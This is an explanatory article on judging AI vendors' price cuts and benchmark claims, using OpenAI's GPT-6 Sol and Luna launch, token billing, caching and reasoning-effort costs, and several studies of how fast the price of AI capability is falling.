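# Are cheaper new AI models really better? How to check price cuts and vendors' benchmark scores

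## What a vendor claims when it launches a cheaper model

AI companies sell access to language models, programs that read and write text, and they replace those models often. When they launch a new model, they usually claim that it costs less than the old one and scores higher on tests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made both claims on 22 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Customers pay by the token, which is usually a word or part of one. Sol costs $2 per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and $10 per million tokens of output, the text the model generates. Luna costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Sol's prices are exactly 50% lower than in the previous generation, GPT-5.6, and that Luna's are 50% lower for input and 58% lower for output.

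OpenAI made equally large claims about quality. It said that Sol beat Claude Opus 5, a model from its rival Anthropic, on a test of office workflows at 9% of the cost per task, and that Sol makes about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor. Both figures come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a close summary of the company's announcement.

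According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI replaced the September model within a week and kept the prices at $2 and $10. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Sol* lists the same prices for the 17 November version. The September launch is still a useful example because OpenAI stated both claims in numbers and an outside evaluator published results the same day.

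### How companies bill for models

These prices apply to OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. ChatGPT subscribers pay a monthly fee, so a cut in token prices may change nothing for them. In August, VeitB (2026) announced lower API prices in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, and added that usage under the Pro, Plus and Business subscriptions would stay the same.

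An API bill starts with the number of input and output tokens. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including the question, any documents, standing instructions and, in a long conversation, the earlier turns. Output tokens are what the model generates, and on Sol each one costs five times as much as an input token. If a customer sends Sol a 10,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary, the input costs 2 cents and the output costs 1 cent.

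Many models also generate thinking tokens as they work through a task before answering. The customer often can't see these tokens but pays for them at the output price. If Sol produces 4,000 thinking tokens before that summary, the bill rises from 3 cents to 7. The number of thinking tokens depends on the task and on a setting called reasoning effort, which the customer controls. On GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the setting runs from "none" to "max", with "xhigh" just below the top. More effort usually means more tokens, but it does not reliably improve the result. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.1 Sol on coding, xhigh scored 3 points higher than max.

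Caching lowers the price of repeated input. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the vendor can store that text in processed form and charge less for reusing it. *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a 90% discount, which brings cached input on Sol to $0.20 per million tokens. Storing the text costs $2.50 per million tokens on Sol, a quarter more than ordinary input, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026). If this charge replaces the ordinary one, caching a passage costs the customer more if it is used only once ($2.50 against $2 per million tokens) but saves money from the second use on ($2.70 against $4 for two uses).

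This matters most for agents, models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to do a job in many steps, because the software around them resends much of the same history at each step. OpenAI's announcement cited GitHub, the code-hosting company, which found that the new caching had more than halved the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* then halved the cached price to $0.10. An agent's bill could fall that week even though the headline prices stayed at $2 and $10.

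Other terms on the price list can lower or raise the bill. Batch jobs, where the customer accepts a delay, cost half the standard price. A request of more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the standard rate for input and 1.5 times the standard rate for output, and Digital Matters points out that the surcharge covers the whole request, not just the excess. Sending GPT-6.2 Sol 270,000 tokens therefore costs $0.54, while sending it 280,000 costs $1.12. TrustList also lists a fast mode for Sol at twice the standard price and an "ultrafast" mode at three times, rising to six times in March 2027. DeepSeek, a Chinese vendor, charges double at peak hours.

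Vendors also sell several models at once, in tiers that run from the most capable to the cheapest. The table gives OpenAI's prices in dollars per million tokens. The GPT-6 rows come from Digital Matters, and the GPT-5.6 rows come from a list that a forum member posted under VeitB's announcement.

| Model | Tier | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before 21 August | flagship | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
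| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | flagship | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | flagship | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | middle | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before 30 July | cheapest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | cheapest | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | cheapest | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

OpenAI disclosed that it measured its 50% cut from the promotional price. Compared with the price before the promotion, Sol's input price fell by 60% and its output price by 67%, and Luna's prices fell by 90% or more between July and September. OpenAI's choice of baseline therefore made the cut look smaller. A vendor that raised a price in spring and halved it in autumn could make its cut look larger by measuring from the raised price.

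The same model name can also refer to different tiers in different generations. In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol is the flagship and Terra is the middle model. In the GPT-6 generation, Astra is the flagship and Sol sits below it. Comparing the new Sol with the old one therefore compares a middle model with a former flagship, which makes the halved price more impressive if the scores hold up. But for a customer who always buys OpenAI's best model, the price rose from $5 and $30 to $10 and $50. OpenAI lowered Astra's rates in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Sol now costs a quarter of Astra's rate, which puts Astra at about $8 and $40, still above the old flagship.

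### Who measures the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In AutomationBench, the workflow test in OpenAI's announcement, agents use 47 tools to carry out business processes across sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Running such a test requires a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets its time limits and retries. A model with a working code editor and three attempts will solve more programming tasks than the same model with no editor and one attempt. A score therefore depends on the model's effort level and the harness as well as the model itself.

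Most scores available on launch day come from the vendor, which picks the tests, the settings and the rival models. OpenAI's AutomationBench result compared Sol at xhigh effort with Claude Opus 5 at max. According to Digital Matters, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about ninety minutes before OpenAI's announcement, so the Claude model in the charts was already the older one. OpenAI based its claim about factual mistakes on conversations in which its users had flagged errors. These are a sensible source of hard cases, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

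An independent run is a result that someone other than the vendor measured. Epoch AI, a research group, runs benchmarks and collects results from others, and ARC Prize, a foundation, verifies scores on its own reasoning puzzles. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, covers the widest range of models. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists more than 600, with a separate entry for each effort level, and combines ten benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. It also breaks down the cost of each task by type of token. The company chooses and weights the ten benchmarks itself, and it published two new versions of the index in the first week of September, so a score from August may not be comparable with one from late September.

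Independent testing showed a much smaller improvement for Sol than OpenAI's figures did. Digital Matters, a small blog, reported the day after launch that Artificial Analysis had given GPT-6 Sol 48 points on the index, against 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had put Luna two points below its predecessor on a separate index for coding agents. An Artificial Analysis article a week later implies the same one-point gap for Sol. These results don't refute OpenAI's claims, because its figures come largely from other tests and a broad index can stay level while some of the skills it measures improve a good deal. But the claim that the new models score higher depended heavily on who chose the tests.

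### Four claims in one announcement

"Better, at half the price" combines four claims: the price per token fell; the price of a given level of capability fell, whichever model supplies it; a finished task costs less; and the model is better at the reader's own work. Each of the first three can be true even if the next one is false.

Suppose a law firm currently uses a model called Ash to summarise leases. Ash costs $10 per million output tokens and scores 70 on a legal benchmark. It uses 2,000 output tokens per lease, so each summary costs 2 cents, not counting input tokens. Of every 100 summaries, 95 are right.

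Now the vendor launches Birch at $5, half the token price of Ash. But Birch scores only 60, and Ash is still the cheapest model that scores 70, so the firm would still pay $10 for the level of capability it has been buying.

Suppose instead that the new model is Cedar, which costs $5 and does score 70. That capability is now cheaper per token. However, Cedar generates so many thinking tokens that it uses 6,000 output tokens on each lease. A summary therefore costs 3 cents, 50% more than with Ash.

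Or suppose it is Elm, which also costs $5 per million tokens and scores 70 but needs only 3,000 tokens per summary, so each summary costs 1.5 cents. But the firm's leases are old scans full of handwritten changes, the benchmark contains nothing like them, and Elm gets 90 in 100 right. The firm still spends less on tokens for each good summary, even counting those spent on bad ones, but it has twice as many wrong summaries, and a lawyer has to find them.

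The price list confirms that GPT-6 Sol's tokens are cheaper. The index scores support the claim about capability, since Sol matches the old flagship at half the price, and Artificial Analysis also measured a lower cost per task on its own tests. The case for Luna is less clear, at least in coding, where the lower price came with a slightly lower independent score. Neither OpenAI nor Artificial Analysis has tested the models on any particular firm's work.

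### Why a price falls

A vendor may cut a price because it has found cheaper ways to run the model for customers. The new model may be smaller, so each token takes less computation, or the vendor may have bought better hardware. The vendor may also have accepted a thinner margin to keep customers, or the cut may be a promotion. Several of these reasons can apply at once.

Turner (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Reveal Cheaper AI Models*, quotes OpenAI's stated reason for the lower prices: "Improvements in caching and inference let us serve these models at lower cost" (inference means running a trained model). A spokesperson told Franzen that the new rates are permanent, so they are not a temporary promotion if the company keeps its word.

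The company had given a similar account on 30 July, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of Terra by 20%. Moyo (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* that GPT-5.6 had helped to optimise part of the infrastructure that runs OpenAI's models. The July cut is in one way easier to interpret than the September one. The models kept their names, so a smaller model can't have been the cause unless OpenAI had swapped the model behind the name. The September models were new and could have been cheaper because they were smaller.

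Competition could also explain the price cuts. Moyo described the July cuts as part of a price war among vendors, and Turner saw the September launches as a reaction to cheap Chinese models, noting that Anthropic announced Opus 5.5 on the same day as a model 40% cheaper than its predecessor. Outsiders can't tell from the price alone which explanation is right, because they don't know what the vendor spends and seldom know how large the model is. At $2, Sol could be making OpenAI more profit per token than GPT-5.6 Sol did at $4, or it could be losing money.

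Buyers planning ahead would want to know the reason for a price cut, because it affects how long the saving lasts. Savings from better software or hardware will probably stay. A promotion has an end date. Franzen's price table lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75 until 31 December 2026, and at twice that afterwards. A vendor that has cut its margin can raise it again. If the saving came from a smaller model, the price may hold for years, but the model may do worse at a task that the buyer relied on and the launch benchmarks didn't cover.

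## Has the price of a given capability fallen?

OpenAI's price cuts are part of a market-wide decline that several researchers have tried to measure. Their estimates of the annual fall range from 7% to more than 99%, largely because the researchers tracked different things.

### Three ways to follow a price

In a hypothetical market, the only model, A, scores 60 on a test and costs $10 per million tokens. A year later, A still costs $10, but two new models are on sale. B scores 60 and costs $2, and C scores 80 and costs $12.

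The price of A did not fall from one year to the next. Economists call an index that tracks the same products over time a matched-model index, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in the consumer price index. The price of getting a score of 60 fell fivefold, from $10 to $2. A customer who always buys the best model pays 20% more than last year, but for a better product.

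All three figures are correct, and each describes a real kind of customer. A firm that built its software around A and still uses it has saved nothing, while a firm that compares models every year and switches to the better deal has cut the price it pays by 80%. Which of OpenAI's cuts count also depends on the method. A matched-model index would include the July cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, because the model kept its name, but would leave out the saving from GPT-6 Sol, because it was released as a new model.

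### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

Most researchers have tracked the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. In a 2025 Epoch AI study covering April 2023 to March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they cover the early years of a new product. Price per token can also mislead when some models use thousands of tokens for reasoning and others use none.

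Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the token problem by pricing a whole benchmark run. They took the number of tokens that each model used from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price on archived Artificial Analysis pages, from April 2024 to November 2025. They used three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix bugs in real software. For each benchmark they fitted this equation, in which t is the date in years:

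log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The key number is β₂, the yearly change in log cost for a model with a given score. A β₂ of −2.3 means the cost falls to a tenth each year.

Before fitting the equation, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer who cares about score and cost would have no reason to choose it. Among the rest, the cost of a given score fell 5 to 10 times a year. With the dropped models included, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The GPQA estimate is based on 93 models, while the SWE-bench estimate is based on only 19 and is much less certain.

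How fast prices fell also depended on the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought*, by Roodman (2026) with Luke Emberson. The report looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, considering different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. It estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about a 13-fold drop each year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

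That summary describes a fall over five years, while Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the period as three years. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) explains that the data begin in 2023 and that the earlier figures are estimates from other research and extrapolated trends.

The 13-fold rate is an average over very different cases. Just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, the cost of that performance falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. Costs also fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on games (7- to 10-fold). TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed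 little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

The summary's most striking example is a 725-fold price drop. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004. But the summary dates o3 to 31 January 2025, while Epoch AI's own list of models dates it to 16 April. OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, on 31 January, so either the name or the date is probably wrong. Luna must also have done very little reasoning, because $0.0004 buys only about 330 output tokens even at its reduced price of $1.20 per million. The saving is real for short exam questions, but it may not carry over to longer work.

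*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, reports an even faster fall of about 30-fold in a year, based on Artificial Analysis' cost per task. The post came out about three weeks after Luna's big price cut, and one very cheap model can greatly change this kind of measure.

### An index for the whole market

Threshold studies measure what a customer would pay if they always found the cheapest suitable model. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how prices changed across the whole market. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Only 500 models have both a price and a score.

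His main tool is a hedonic regression, which economists have long used for computers and other products that improve quickly. It estimates how much more the market charges for better products and then asks how the price of the same quality changes over time. For AI models the equation is:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β is the increase in log price associated with one more step of capability. The term δ(month) is the price level in a given month for a model of fixed capability, and its values over time form the index.

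In year two of the toy market, models A and B both score 60 and cost $10 and $2, which average $4.47 on a log scale. That score cost $10 in year one, so the hedonic fall is 55%. This is smaller than the 80% fall in the cheapest price because A is still on sale at $10 and counts as much as B. The regression uses the third model, C, to estimate how much 20 extra points add to the price.

No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu had to estimate a single capability number for each model from whatever scores it had. He borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem with pupils who sat different papers:

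logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

In this equation, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with scores from both older and newer models serve as anchors. They put a model from 2024 on the same scale as one from 2026, even if the two share few tests.

From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40% a year (1 − e^(−0.51)), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. When he followed the same models from month to month, he found a fall of 0.07 in logs, or 7% a year. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. The whole quality-adjusted fall came from new models that were more capable than the old ones and cost about as much.

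The fall also came in steps. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. In each of the three months with the largest falls, the models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. Vendors seldom cut the price of an existing model during this period, so a customer who kept using the same model missed nearly all of the fall.

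The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Its changes add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Zhu's data end before the September price cuts, and OpenAI cut Luna's price only in the last two days they cover, so he can't tell from them whether the fall has resumed. The first version of his paper also included August prices and reported a yearly log fall of 0.73. But the August prices came from live pages instead of archived ones, which changed the set of listings almost completely. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero. Zhu's November version therefore stops in July and replaces the 0.73 with 0.51.

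### Six suspect benchmarks

The index depends on the capability scale, so Zhu checked the scale for faults. One possible fault is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. He compared models from different release years that had the same estimated capability, because newer models that do unexpectedly well on one benchmark may have seen its questions. Scores differed by release year on six of the nine anchors he could test this way: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, the AI2 science questions and GPQA Diamond. This pattern is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years differ in other ways too.

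Zhu then rebuilt the scale without these six. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The price index changed a good deal. He calculated it under three treatments of the error in the capability estimates, because he does not know which is right:

| Treatment of error in capability | Yearly log fall, all ten anchors | Yearly log fall, six removed |
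|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range (chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Estimates shrunk toward the average, most where least certain | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 |

In percentage terms, the range is a fall of 29% to 59% a year. The slowdown of 0.17 is clear under two of the three treatments, but too uncertain to establish under the one Zhu chose in advance. Without the six benchmarks, two of the three intervals also include the possibility of no fall.

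The rate can change even when the ranking stays the same, because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. With all ten anchors and the estimates taken at face value, one step up in capability (a standard deviation) typically went with a price about 2.7 times as high. Without the six, the price was about 1.6 times as high. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about one and a half steps on either scale. If each step goes with a price 2.7 times as high, getting that improvement at an unchanged price is equivalent to about a fourfold price cut over the 18 months. If the figure is 1.6, it is equivalent to about a twofold cut.

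Removing the six benchmarks narrowed some gaps between models and widened others, but left almost all the models in the same order. Stretching the whole scale evenly would have made no difference, because the price of each step would have shrunk in proportion.

The audit also matters for the threshold studies, because GPQA Diamond, one of the six, provides Gundlach and colleagues' largest sample and is the main measure in Epoch AI's report. If recent cheap models were trained on its questions, some of the apparent saving comes from memorised answers. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole saving, because Gundlach and colleagues found a similar fall on the AIME problems and Epoch AI's figures for mathematics are above its average.

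### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Study | What it prices | Which models it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | a token | cheapest at a fixed performance level | Apr 2023 to Mar 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a benchmark run | those no earlier model beats on both score and cost | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Roodman | a benchmark question | cheapest model and setting at a fixed score | since 2023 | 13-fold (92%) |
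| Zhu, quality-adjusted | a token | all with prices and scores | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, matched models | a token | the same ones each month | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.1-fold (7%) |

Part of the gap comes from following the cheapest model instead of the whole market, as in the toy example. Zhu gives every model the same weight, so an overpriced model that hardly anyone uses holds the index up. He could check the effect of usage for 56 models in 2025, with records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. For these models, the index fell roughly 7-fold a year without usage weights and 22-fold with them (1.94 and 3.07 in natural logs). Buyers on that marketplace had evidently moved toward models that were better value. But even the unweighted rate is far above the rate for his full sample, so these 56 models are a poor guide to the rest.

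The difference between cheapest and average prices can't explain the whole gap between the studies, though. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell only 37% a year. Above the 75th percentile it fell 57% a year, although only seven models qualified at the start. These are threshold measures, like Gundlach and colleagues', but both declines are well below the 80 to 90% they found.

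Counting tokens instead of tasks could explain some of the remainder, but it can either overstate or understate the fall in price. Extra tokens can cancel out a lower price, as they did with Cedar in the lease example. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, found that the model with the lower list price cost more in total in 32% of comparisons between two models. Gundlach and colleagues cite rising token use as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's from 2025. If a new model can reach the same score with fewer tokens, the cost of a task falls faster than the price of a token. Epoch AI's 2026 method includes these savings because it uses the cheapest reasoning setting. Luna's 330 tokens are an extreme example of such savings.

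The measured fall also depends on the level of capability and the period. Prices fall fastest for capabilities that were recently the best available, and the median model of January 2025 was well short of that. Zhu's window also includes seven months of flat prices in 2026 and leaves out 2023 and 2024. Starting it just one month later, in February 2025, lowers his rate from 0.51 to 0.43. An OECD index that covers more kinds of AI model fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 59% a year, which is at the top of Zhu's range.

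Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task himself but got no usable answer. He multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses on Artificial Analysis' test suite. Two versions of the resulting series rise by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and a third falls by 0.48, but all three intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. His series would therefore miss any drop in a model's token use over its life. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data over the same months. He therefore says that his data cannot test the 13-fold fall, and his failure to find a decline per task is no evidence against it.

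Zhu's list prices also leave out discounts for caching, batch jobs and negotiated contracts. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, provides some evidence of what businesses actually pay. Fortune (2026) reports Ramp's finding that the effective price American businesses pay per million tokens fell about 41% from its March 2026 peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. This fall is much larger than any in Zhu's figures for 2026, but the two are compatible because the Ramp data extend past the July price cuts and buyers were also changing what they bought. The share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable ones, dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. In the toy market, a firm that moves from C to B pays $2 instead of $12 even though no vendor has changed a price, but it gets a weaker model.

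Which of these estimates applies to a buyer depends on how willing they are to switch models. Buyers who stayed with the same models in 2025 and early 2026 could expect something close to the 7% figure. To get the fivefold and larger falls, they had to need a fixed level of performance on work resembling the benchmarks, and switch whenever a cheaper model reached that level.

### How much of the fall is efficiency

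Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much of the fall came from better models, cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many companies can sell access to the same open model, they argue, its price should stay near the cost of running it. They measured how fast the cost of a given score fell among open models and divided out the decline in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. For instance, if the cost of a score on open models fell 4.2-fold in a year while chips became 1.4 times cheaper for the same work, dividing 4.2 by 1.4 would leave 3.

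They attribute this factor to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data, small models trained on the output of large ones, and designs that use only part of the network for each token. To estimate the effect of competition, they compared closed models with open ones. Closed models' prices fell slightly faster. In the middle band of GPQA scores, closed models' prices dropped suddenly while open models' prices did not, which suggests that vendors cut their margins there. Algorithms contributed more than either hardware or competition.

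The split between gains from algorithms and gains from hardware depends on its assumptions. In a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. His measure includes memory and communication between chips, which also limit how fast a model can run. If hardware was already improving in these respects in 2024 and 2025, some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to algorithms came from better chips. This hardly matters to the buyer, because either kind of saving is likely to last.

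A more serious objection is that part of the fall may be a subsidy to users, which economists' usual data can't confirm or rule out. Nils H. Lehr raised this in a comment under the article by Roodman and Bye, pointing out that AI companies have made large losses with investors' money. Zhu likewise warns that posted prices may be far from cost. Open models offer some reassurance, since their prices fell almost as fast and the companies that host them have less market power. But hosts can sell at a loss too, and nobody outside these companies can see how many do.

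*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) also supports the view that the models themselves have become more efficient. It measures the expected cost of getting one correct answer and attributes most of the progress to new models. Common techniques for improving an existing model's answers, such as taking a majority vote over several answers or having the model revise its own work, rarely improved results enough to justify their cost. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of a correct answer in *Cost-of-Pass* fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

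Meanwhile, the best models became much more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a frontier model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Vendors may therefore have been getting higher scores by using more computation. This accounted for about half the progress on GPQA Diamond, where scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run fixed. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

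Higher spending doesn't always mean lower efficiency, because newer models also take on bigger jobs. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, which the customer pays for every time, whereas a vendor can spread the cost of training over all its users. A person would also charge more for a longer job, so it makes sense to compare the cost of running an agent with the cost of paying a person for the same task. Public data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, allow a rough comparison. For tasks that a model completes about half the time, its cost as a share of the human cost has not risen as models have improved. The calculation uses list prices and fills some gaps with assumptions, but it suggests that customers are spending more mostly because the tasks are larger.

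## Working out what a finished task costs

To turn a price list into a bill, a buyer has to count tokens. For one request to a model, the calculation is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Thinking tokens count as output. The buyer knows the prices in advance but not the number of output tokens, which varies enormously between models. In the first version of their study of price reversals, from March 2026, Lingjiao Chen, Zou and their co-authors gave two models, for example, the same probability question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both solved it in much the same way and got the right answer.

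| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Total output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Output price per million | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of the output | $0.0143 | $0.0370 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost 79% less per output token than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but used 25 times as many thinking tokens, so its output cost 2.6 times as much. Its total cost, including input tokens, was about 2.5 times as high.

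### How often the cheaper model costs more

For the first version of the study, Zou and his co-authors ran eight models on nine sets of tasks, with 11,872 questions in all. They defined a model's list price as its input price plus its output price and compared all 28 pairs of models on each set, for a total of 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The share ranged from 11% on open-ended chat to 32% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

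They then recalculated every bill as if thinking tokens were free. The average number of reversals per task set fell from 6.1 to 1.8, so thinking tokens caused most of the reversals.

Most of the reversals behind the 21.8% figure involve either Claude Haiku 4.5 or two pairs of models with almost equal list prices. Haiku was one of the eight models tested, and it ran with its thinking switched off, which made it very cheap for its list price. In the paper's cost figures, it is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals, including the most extreme one, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku. Another 16 come from the two closely priced pairs, one of which is GPT-5.2 at $15.75 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at $14. Without Haiku and those two pairs, 14 of 171 comparisons are reversed, or 8%. A large gap in list price is therefore a better guide than the 21.8% suggests, provided both models have thinking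 switched on. But the exceptions can still be expensive. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, although its list price was 78% lower.

The second version, from May 2026, covers 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents. The share of reversals rose to 32%, and *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) puts the number of comparisons at 336. In this version, Zou and his co-authors name a second major cause, the number of steps an agent takes. One model may take ten times as many steps as another on the same task.

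Two models with the same list price can also cost very different amounts to use. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, according to a price table in a blog post by Willison (2026). Astra's cached input cost four times as much as Fable's. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra matched Fable's score on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task.

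You can't tell which model is cheaper from a single trial, because the same model can use very different numbers of thinking tokens on the same question. In the first version of their study, Zou and his co-authors sent each AIME question to three models six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. In the worst case, with GPT-5 Mini, it used 9.7 times as many. The second version also includes the 9.7 figure.

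Costs vary even more from one question to the next. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the cost per question was more than twice the mean on several task sets. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, a trial on 100 tasks gives the average cost to within about 20%, and a trial on 400 to within about 10%. With only five tasks, the standard error is about 90% of the mean, which is too large for the average to be much use.

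### Reasoning effort

The same model can also cost several times as much at one effort setting as at another. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of their settings on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could gain nothing, the highest setting still cost more, by a factor of up to 42.

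On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change real software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Part of the increase came from more thinking at each step, but the agent also took more steps, calling the model 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7. Its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

Switching reasoning off can also make a task cost more. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with effort set to "none" and 5.4 at low effort. It used fewer thinking tokens with reasoning off, but the extra calls meant reprocessing its growing history many more times, so the task cost 4.6 times as much.

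Models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but not always. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each agent task only once per setting, so chance explains some of these changes. In a smaller check with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as chance would produce. Higher effort may therefore not make any particular task more likely to fail, but a buyer who pays for it isn't guaranteed a better result.

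Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found that extra thinking helped most on tasks where each step depends on the last, such as competition mathematics and programming, and least on tasks that mainly require recalling facts. It also helped less at the upper settings. When GPT-5.5 went from high to xhigh on the science exam GPQA Diamond, its score rose by 0.3 percentage points while it used about 1.7 times as many tokens, judging by the paper's efficiency scores. All three work for Lenovo, which sells hardware for running models in-house, but that interest is more relevant to their comparison of cloud and in-house costs than to this result.

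Default effort settings differ between vendors. Moon found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna used medium effort if a request didn't specify a setting, while Anthropic documented high effort as the default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. A trial with default settings would therefore compare the GPT-5.6 models at medium effort with Anthropic's models at high effort.

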